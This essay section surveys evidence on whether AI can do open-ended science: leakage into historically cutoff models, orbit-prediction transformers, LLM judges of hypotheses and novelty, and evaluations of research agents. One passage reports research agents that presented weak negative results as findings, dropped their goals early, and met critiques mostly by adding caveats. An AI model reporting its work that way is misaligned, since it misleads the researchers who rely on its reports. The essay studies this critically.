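A fair Einstein Test of a strong model may be impossible for now. A weak model's failure would mean more if the same model could solve ordinary exercises from an 1899 physics textbook, because that would show that it understood the physics of its time and was missing only the new idea.

Talkie can't take Hassabis's test, because by 1930 people had been writing about general relativity for 15 years. Levine and colleagues instead tested whether such models, trained on text from before digital computers existed, could learn to program. They gave the models some short Python programs as examples and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than models trained on web pages, though larger ones did slightly better than smaller ones. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. One model, given a program that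 encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

That is far from inventing a theory, but the model must have worked out that decoding reverses encoding from examples in a notation it had never seen. If larger models keep improving at this, the trend could be more informative than a single failed attempt to rediscover relativity.

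### How later knowledge gets in

Leakage is the opposite problem, since it can make a model look more inventive than it is. Luo and colleagues check for it partly by measuring how surprising a model finds short descriptions of dated events:

surprise = −log₂ p(description) ÷ length in bytes.

Here p is the probability the model gives to the description, and a byte is about one letter of English. Talkie's average surprise rises from 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff to 1.61 for events after it. For a 100-letter description, the difference is about 47 bits, so the model gives the description of a typical later event a probability roughly 100 trillion times lower than that of a typical earlier one. TypewriterLM's average surprise rises from 1.24 to 1.60. A modern Llama model shows no such rise over the same years.

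Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. The version of Talkie trained for conversation gave the right year and another correct detail for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 after it. When any correct detail counted, its score on the later events was 0.9%. One version of TypewriterLM was correct on 6.2% of the events before its own cutoff and on one of the 1,168 after it, the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

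These low numbers may understate how much the models have read about later events. If TypewriterLM recalls only about one in 16 of the events that it should have read about, then for each later event it recalls, it could have read about at least 16. Talkie scored zero by the stricter standard, but in an earlier run of the test it described the New Deal of 1933. Levine and colleagues report that it has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to 张, it can sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

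Two of TypewriterLM's leaks were the founding of the Czechoslovak republic in 1918 and, in an earlier version of the model, America's Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to long-running publications that the library had dated by their first volume. The record of the House of Representatives, for example, began in 1789, so a program that checked only the starting date let in volumes from the late twentieth century.

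Modern editors also add introductions and footnotes to old books. Newer AI systems read scans more accurately than conventional software, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

Even a model trained on perfectly clean text can pick up modern knowledge when developers teach it to hold a conversation. GPT-1900 learned to converse from answers that a modern LLM had written. Talkie learned from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then Claude graded its answers and took part in practice conversations. After this kind of training, an earlier version of Talkie answered in lists, like a modern chatbot. Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM's practice conversations. Apart from common words such as "the", nearly every word of an answer had to come from a particular passage written before 1913.

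*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a serious failure in dating training texts. Liu wanted to train a model of classical Chinese only on text written up to 1840, but the available books had no dates. The first attempt gave each book the date of the first dynasty named in its opening lines. For example, the program read the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, as the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. As a result, the training text contained hardly anything from the two centuries before 1840 but included some twentieth-century works.

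Liu used an LLM to date the books again, and deleted passages that mentioned later people, publishers or reigns. A search for other signs of later writing still found at least four whole books from after 1840, and 2,741 notes by an editor who worked in 1924. The new model's measured surprise was clearly higher for events after 1840, but none of Liu's tests on the model revealed the later material that remained. Its surprise also began to rise in the 1820s, because the court records in its training text stopped in 1820. The measure therefore shows roughly which years a model's training text covers well, but can't show that the text contains nothing later.

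A small leak of later text into the training data could invalidate an Einstein Test. A 10,000-token chapter on relativity could contain the whole answer, yet it would make up less than one five-millionth of TypewriterLM's training text and would hardly change the model's average surprise at historical events.

### What a success would show

Suppose that we think a model has a 5% chance of being able to invent general relativity, and that it will certainly succeed if it can. Suppose also that if it can't, there is a 10% chance that a leak will let it succeed anyway. After a success, the probability that the model really invented the theory is

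0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 34%.

If better filtering lowers the chance of a leak to 1%, the same success raises the probability to about 84%. These made-up numbers illustrate why checking the training text may be as useful as improving the model.

Testers can also supply the answer without meaning to. They know the theory of relativity, so they can write prompts that lead towards it and recognise a promising sentence among hundreds of bad ones, which no physicist in 1911 could have done. Testers could reduce this problem by fixing the prompts in advance, publishing every answer and making the system choose which of its theories to submit. Even then, passing would show only that the system can invent a theory when somebody has told it which problem to work on.

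### Removing the names instead of the later text

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid the shortage of old text by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms, then seeing whether a model can reconstruct the solution. They can therefore test the strongest current models. But those models were trained on many accounts of the discoveries, so the test works only if the rewriting keeps them from recognising the discoveries.

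*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much disguising a known theory can affect the results. An OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence, such as Einstein's rather than Lorentz's. Each case had three versions: one with the real names, one with the names replaced, and one with the names replaced and the figures for how well each explanation fitted the data removed. There were 12 trials for each version of each case, and guessing would score 50%.

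| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Relying on memory of who turned out to be right can't be the only reason the model's score fell when names were removed, because the score also fell on invented cases, which had no history to remember. Names probably also carry useful meaning, so removing them makes a problem harder even for someone reasoning through it instead of recalling the answer.

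Relativity is the exception. The model was right every time, probably because the algebra is recognisable whatever letters it uses. So replacing the names doesn't work for the theory that people most want to test. The experiment was small and used one fairly small model, and the paper doesn't generalise from its five cases.

Artificial worlds are a better way to rule out memory, since nobody has written about their laws. Shalyt and colleagues add that if AI could find simple theories in artificial worlds, or rediscover old ones in a clean historical test, but found nothing comparable in the real world, the remaining laws of physics might be too complicated or too hard to test.

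### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

The orbit experiment that Djajadikerta uses as a warning was a test in such a world, although its law was a familiar one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, wanted to know whether a transformer could get from predicting planets, as Kepler did, to the law behind their motion, as Newton did. They proceeded as follows:

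1. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and turned the positions of the planets and their sun into sequences of tokens.
2. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. It had read no text, so it knew nothing about physics.
3. They checked its predictions on new solar systems. It accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.
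4. They trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet.
5. They used a program that searches for formulas to find the one that best described the forces it predicted.

If the transformer had learned Newton's law, the program should have found

F = G m₁m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. It found nonsense instead, and different nonsense for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the best formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

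Predicting the force is a slightly unfair test. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, so its mass hardly affects its orbit, and a model can learn almost nothing about that mass from orbits alone. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance. The transformer also predicted forces badly in our own solar system, where it had been given 1% of the true forces as examples.

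Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason in the board game Othello. They trained models on lists of moves, and the models' top choice for the next move was legal about 90% of the time or more. Then they trained a model further to draw the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed the same moves as the real one. The model had learned little more about the board than it needed to predict the next move. Similarly, a model can predict an orbit by continuing its shape, without working out a force.

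The architecture may matter too. In a simpler task, models had to track a marker moving left and right among five positions. The test measured whether a model treated two lists of moves alike when they left the marker in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM, an older type of network that carries memory from step to step, scored 0.78. But on Othello every type of network did poorly.

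### Changes that recover the law

Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work, from 2023, in which Lemos and others used a neural network to recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits. Lemos and others built Newton's laws of motion into the network, which helped a lot because the network was then already set up to find forces.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer can learn a correct model of planetary motion with much weaker assumptions. It identifies three things that the transformer in Vafa and colleagues' experiment lacked, and finds that supplying them is enough.

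The first is smoothness in space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into about 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. Before training, a transformer treats neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, so it has to learn which positions are close together. The second is stability, which keeps small errors in position from making the predictions inaccurate.

The third is a preference for the recent past, and this one decides which theory the model learns. A model that sees a long stretch of an orbit can fit an ellipse to it, as Kepler did. A model that sees only the last few positions can't, and has to work out how the planet is accelerating. For short time steps Δt, Newton's laws give

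x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) − GM·x(t) ÷ |x(t)|³ · Δt²,

where x is the planet's position relative to its star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the third if the model knows the law and the star's mass. Showing the model less of the past makes the law more useful to it.

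So the failure that Vafa and colleagues found was an engineering problem, at least for orbits. A transformer can learn Newton's physics if researchers change how they present the data and how far back the model can look. More data or a bigger model might not have helped, because the original transformer already predicted almost perfectly, which left little error for training to correct.

The researchers knew which law they were looking for and could adjust the training until it appeared. For an unknown law, nobody could tell which adjustment was right. This objection has some force, but physicists assume smoothness and dependence on the recent past for most systems, not only those involving gravity. Developers could try a few such assumptions on any new problem and see which gives the simplest law that fits the data.

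Neither experiment tests the kind of discovery that Zahavy says LLMs can't make, because data on the orbits was plentiful. Vafa and colleagues trained their transformer on ten million solar systems, whereas Newton had only one to work from.

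## Judging which problems and ideas are worth pursuing

Researchers who test whether a model can rediscover gravity have already chosen a problem they know is worthwhile, whereas working scientists have to choose before anyone knows what a problem will yield. That choice is much harder to score than a proof or a predicted orbit.

One reason is that the score comes late. Lean can check a proof as soon as someone finishes it, but biologists took 34 years to see the worth of Mendel's theory. The score also depends on what other people need and what they already have. A second cure for a disease is usually worth less than the first, even if finding it took as much insight.

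The score is noisy too. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. If half of the variation in a score is noise, the best guess at a paper's quality is

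average + 0.5 × (score − average).

A paper that scores four points above average is then probably only about two points better than average. The top-scoring paper in a large pile is likewise probably not as good as its score.

Scientists have to judge what is worth pursuing when they choose a problem, rank ideas for solving it and decide whether to give up. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to these judgments because it works best when scores are plentiful, quick and accurate. Most of the evidence about AI concerns ranking ideas, which is the easiest of the three to test.

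### How scientists rated AI's hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, invited the authors of 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal publishes them, to rate hypotheses that LLMs had generated about their own research. The preprints came from biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. The study worked like this:

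1. An LLM read each paper and extracted its central puzzle, the background and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers discarded puzzles and backgrounds that came too close to giving the hypotheses away.
2. They gave the puzzle and background to 26 LLMs, which proposed hypotheses of their own. Seven of these were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.
3. Each scientist received five hypotheses about their paper, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. The scientist rated each one for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it.

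In all, 6,749 scientists took part. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them.

The 19 models without reasoning tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. The reasoning models' hypotheses varied more, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in variety between these and the human authors' hypotheses. So the lack of variety seems to be a weakness of models without reasoning, and developers seem to have largely fixed it already.

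One weakness of all 26 models was that they hardly ever proposed a null hypothesis, which in this study means a bet that an effect people expect is absent, such as that a popular supplement does nothing for migraine. Scientists seldom make such bets either (only 0.8% of the papers contained one), but every model made them far less often. Even when a paper contained a null hypothesis, no model proposed one in 90.6% of cases. Giving the models more of the paper to read didn't close the gap, and AI agents that could search the web rarely proposed null hypotheses either.

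Bao and colleagues suspect that models propose few null hypotheses partly because of their training data, since scientists tend not to publish negative results. Training models to please people is another possible cause, but models without this training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a scientist who has seen an effect fail to appear in a pilot study can easily predict its absence, while a model given only the puzzle has no information about the pilot. Still, claims of absence can be very important. Einstein's decision to do without the ether was roughly such a claim, and a system that always assumes that expected effects exist would probably miss it.

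The scientists in the study were also cautious. Their rating of how likely a hypothesis was to be true predicted whether they wanted to pursue it about two and a half times as strongly as their rating of its novelty. They preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, although they rated these as less novel. More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the AI's hypotheses, but they didn't rate them as less novel, feasible or probable.

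### A judge trained on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues then asked LLMs to rate the hypotheses on the same scale. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure, so the two sets of ratings shared at most about 12% of their variation. The scientists gave weak ideas very low scores, while the LLMs gave nearly every idea a moderately good score. Encouraging the LLMs to use extreme scores made little difference.

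The LLMs also favoured AI-generated ideas. DeepSeek-R1 rated their novelty at 7.30 out of 9 on average, compared with 6.20 for the authors' own hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages were 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings don't support this preference. This is a problem for Branwen's daydreaming loop, which relies on an LLM to throw out bad ideas.

The researchers next trained a judge of their own, starting from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They converted the ratings into pairs in which one scientist had rated hypothesis a above hypothesis b. The model gives each hypothesis a score s, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a prediction:

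P(the scientist prefers a to b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b)).

If a scores one point higher, the model predicts a 73% chance that the scientist prefers it, and if a scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training fits these predictions to the scientists' real preferences, and it pushes the scores further apart when the scientist's ratings were further apart.

The table shows how often each judge picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher. Guessing would get 50%.

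| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge for biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained judge for social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best existing model trained on general human preferences | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

Bao and colleagues report that their trained judges beat the strongest alternatives by up to 27%. They also report that the judges agreed with scientists more often than human reviewers agreed with each other. At 46 conferences, two independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. But this comparison is loose, because the judges predicted one person's preference between two short hypotheses, while the reviewers compared whole papers.

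This result favours the engineering view, because training on ratings would not have helped if LLMs had no way to represent what scientists value. A fairly small transformer learned from a few thousand scientists something that much larger models had not picked up from reading the literature. In GIANTS, a small specially trained model also beat large general ones.

However, a model that predicts scientists' ratings may still fail to predict which hypotheses are worth pursuing. The scientists spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey, and nobody tested the hypotheses. A model trained to predict what scientists will pursue would also learn their preference for safe ideas. One trained on biologists' ratings in 1866 would presumably have given Mendel's ideas a low score. Bao and colleagues similarly say that a model can learn a field's current taste, but that it is harder to reproduce how a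 community's taste changes over time.

A judge with 69% accuracy would also make many mistakes. Suppose it picks the better of any two hypotheses 69% of the time and uses a knockout tournament to find the best of eight. The best hypothesis must win three rounds, so it would win the tournament about 33% of the time (0.69³), compared with 12.5% if the judge picked at random.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

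A better test of an idea is to try it. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University tested research ideas about prompting language models this way, in two stages.

For the first stage, described in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers to write one idea each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics. Removing near-duplicates left only about 5%, which the agent then ranked. An LLM rewrote all the human and AI ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing their source. The reviewers judged the AI's ideas significantly more novel than the human ones, and perhaps slightly less feasible.

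For the second stage, described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one of the ideas. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing who or what had come up with the ideas. All scores are out of 10.

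| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

On every measure, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas and ended up slightly lower. With only 43 projects, the difference in final scores could be due to chance. So the study shows that expert reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas, but not that those ideas were worse than the human ones.

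The way the agent selected its ideas may explain part of the fall. Its ranking step used the model that was best at identifying which papers a conference had accepted. This kind of filter favours ideas that appeal to reviewers, including some that look better than they are. Each human researcher wrote only one idea, so the human ideas weren't filtered this way.

The people who carried out the ideas could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. This made the test fair, but it also kept them from changing an idea when it ran into trouble, as researchers normally do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, so the scores are little evidence about current models. The more lasting lesson is that experts can badly misjudge untested ideas, often more so when the ideas come from an LLM.

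### Whether an idea is new

Novelty should be the easiest part of an idea's worth to judge, because it depends mostly on what people have already published. In October 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit, tested how well LLMs judge it. For *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected papers submitted to ICLR, another leading AI conference, and searched the reviews for passages that praised or disputed a paper's originality.

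Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* used 154 ideas from highly rated papers, where reviewers had praised the originality and none had disputed it, and 145 from rejected papers, where reviewers had disputed the originality and none had praised it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied another 154 ideas when given only a research area and asked for something novel. The researchers assumed that Claude's ideas were less novel than the best human ones. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs of human and Claude ideas, including 25 that the strongest LLM judge had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time.

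The six LLM judges were very sensitive to wording. In some cases, telling a judge that reviewers had found only one of the two ideas novel changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs and moved its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The same change in wording raised one judge's accuracy and lowered another's.

How well models judged one idea at a time also depended on the setup. The standard prompt warned judges not to give credit for trivial contributions. Removing that warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 69 to 82 out of 100 on the set that included AI-generated ideas, but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78 to 70. Letting judges read related papers or reason for longer helped some but not others. Two systems built specifically to assess novelty did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 with a simple prompt.

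When two prompts produce opposite verdicts on the same pair, the verdicts can't both be correct, whether or not the labels are right. The accuracy figures are less certain because the reviewers had read whole papers, while the judges saw only abstracts with the results removed. The human ideas in the less novel group also came from papers with very low ratings, so a judge could do well by recognising weak papers without knowing whether the ideas were new.

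An LLM may be better at recognizing novelty than its answers suggest. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's estimate of an idea's novelty from its internal activations as it reasons, then gives the model that estimate before it answers. This improved the model's judgements by an average of 22.3% over strong alternatives. If the result holds more widely, LLMs misjudge novelty partly because their answers don't use information they already have, which is easier to fix than a lack of information.

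### From questions to whole projects

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* that models' scores on research questions only sometimes predict how good they are at research. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics broke real research projects into 43 typical tasks and wrote or collected 1,125 questions about them. The researchers then had models work on eight whole projects, in which a model proposed a hypothesis, a simulator or another program tested it, and the model tried again.

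Models that scored well on questions often succeeded in projects too. For instance, models that were good at predicting the properties of molecules were also good at designing them. But there were also striking cases of high scores with poor project results, and of low scores with good ones.

- No model was good at questions about transition metal complexes, which are metal atoms with other molecules attached. But three of the models found the complex whose electrons an electric field distorts most easily, out of 1.37 million candidates, within 100 suggestions.
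- The best models scored highly on questions about individual chemical reactions. They struggled to plan a synthesis with many steps, because they often proposed invalid molecules or reactions along the way. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, did best.

These mismatches make sense. In the metal project, a model didn't have to start with the right answer, since the simulator showed whether each suggestion was an improvement. It only had to be roughly right about which direction to try next. In the synthesis project, one invalid step could ruin a route, so being right about most reactions was not enough.

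Song and colleagues tested models from 2025, so their question scores and project results are probably out of date. The projects also tested a limited kind of judgement, because in each one people had already decided what to look for, which hypotheses to allow and how to score them.

### Knowing when to give up

An open-ended project has no simulator to report steady progress, so researchers have to decide for themselves whether an approach is failing. This depends on how hard they expect the problem to be. Suppose that an approach has a 50% chance of being workable and that, if it is, each day brings a 20% chance of success. After ten days without success, the chance that it is workable is

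0.5 × 0.8^10 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8^10 + 0.5) ≈ 10%,

and it is probably time to try something else. But if a workable approach brings only a 1% chance of success each day, ten days of failure lower the estimate only to about 47%. The same record of failure can be a reason to stop or no reason at all.

In the August 2026 paper that describes the NeurIPS experiment, Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents handle such decisions. They found two research teams whose papers were not yet public and gave an agent the central question of each paper. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The two teams, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers.

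They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the directions they first proposed closely resembled those the human researchers had taken. But they tested those directions on small or artificial datasets, concluded that the ideas didn't work and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after that, although they finished with hours to spare and had spent less than half of the money for the model.

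So the agents gave up too early on the promising ideas and too late on the poor ones, despite good advice. As instructed, they sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human researchers raised later. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

These AI reviewers readily rejected papers, which differs from what Bao and colleagues found. This may be because a finished paper gives a critic far more to work with than a one-sentence hypothesis. The rejections also suggest that recognising a failing project and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and that the agents mainly lacked the second.

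Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all of the same failures. Developers have since released several stronger models.

Training could probably improve this kind of judgement, but it would be expensive. For a single project like these, a method that compares eight attempts at each problem would need 48 days of agent time and up to $24,000 in model costs, plus the cost of days of expert grading. Developers can train on a very large number of mathematics problems for the same money, so they have a reason to improve mathematical ability first, whatever the architecture can do.

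### Choosing the problem

People chose the questions in all of these studies, and also compiled the list of about 4,000 mathematical problems for OpenAI's October release. Studies in which a model chooses its own questions are harder to run, because someone has to judge whether the choice was good.

The simplest approach is to look only at the questions that models write. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared such questions with the ones that researchers pursued in recent papers. LLM judges consistently rated the models' questions as highly novel, and favoured them even more strongly in side-by-side comparisons. Human experts disagreed with the LLM judges. Many of the models' questions were narrow or stayed too close to the source material, which the LLM judges often missed unless they were told to look for it.

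METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave models the more practical task of designing new AI tests that its own researchers would find useful. This requires deciding what is worth measuring, which is close to choosing a research problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

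METR's staff are good judges of what METR needs, so this is fairly strong evidence that the models were bad at the task. But usefulness to METR depends on what it has already built, what it can afford and what it plans to do next, so a capable outsider might also propose tests that its staff didn't want. Comparing the models with such people would help to show whether the models had poor judgement or lacked information.

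A few systems have gone from choosing an idea to writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues list AI Scientist-v2, which came up with its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote three papers for an ICLR 2025 workshop. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance. Conference reviewing is noisy, so one success in three is weak evidence of whether the problem was worth choosing. Workshops also usually accept less ambitious work than the main conference.

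If models turn out to be bad at choosing problems, their training may explain it. Bao and colleagues point out that developers mostly train models to predict, and argue that a system for discovery needs something like curiosity, a drive to look for data that contradicts its predictions. Machine learning researchers have spent years studying ways to reward this. But a system rewarded only for surprise would seek out random noise, which is always unpredictable but useless, so it would still need to judge which surprises matter.

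### Work that somebody will pay for

Economic value is easier to measure than scientific value, because what people pay for something shows what they think it is worth. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent achieved this on 2.5% of the projects.

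Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

A rise like this can change whether it makes sense to use an agent at all. Suppose that a designer charges $500 for a job, and that running an agent and checking its work costs $60. A client who tries the agent first and hires the designer if it fails saves, on average,

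success rate × $500 − $60.

At these invented prices, the client loses about $48 per job if the success rate is 2.5% and saves about $147 if it is 41.3%. The cost of checking matters because a client who can't tell good work from bad would have to pay an expert to look at every result, and so would save nothing.

The index is a good test of value but a poor test of novelty. Before a freelancer sees a project, a client has already decided that the result is worth paying for and described what they want. Most clients want a competent example of something familiar, such as a logo that suits their company or a video that explains their product. The result is new in the sense that nobody has made that exact logo or video before, but it doesn't have to teach anybody anything. The price also reflects what one client will pay, while a scientific result can be worth far more than that to people who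 never pay for it. An agent could score 100% without making a discovery, and a scientist who makes important discoveries might fail to produce a satisfactory logo.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers from its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think tests made up of checkable tasks give a misleading picture of how close it is to doing research by itself. All three also worked on the study in which researchers rejected the agents' papers, and they cite it as evidence.

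METR's figures support the first half of this claim. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

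But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. The gap could still be growing if models are improving even faster on checkable tasks, but finding out would require measuring performance on both kinds of task on the same scale at two different times. The rejected papers come from a single summer, so they can show that a gap exists but not that it is growing.

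The *Remote Labor Index* counts against a simple version of the claim. No program can decide whether a client would accept a piece of design work, so people have to judge it. The top score still rose steeply in little more than a year, so rapid progress evidently doesn't require an automatic checker.

A more accurate dividing line may be whether someone has already specified what a good result would be. Freelance clients do this in their instructions, and mathematicians do it when they state a conjecture. Agents did much worse when they had to decide what would count as an answer, as in the rejected papers, or what was worth doing, as with METR's request for new tests. This would also explain why the agents could do all the engineering in the rejected papers and still fail.

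Even there, models may be improving while their score stays at zero useful tests, as happened when they were learning to add. METR could find out by asking its researchers how many hours they would need to turn each AI-designed test into one they would use. If that number fell from one generation of models to the next, models would be getting closer to designing useful tests, even if none had produced one yet.
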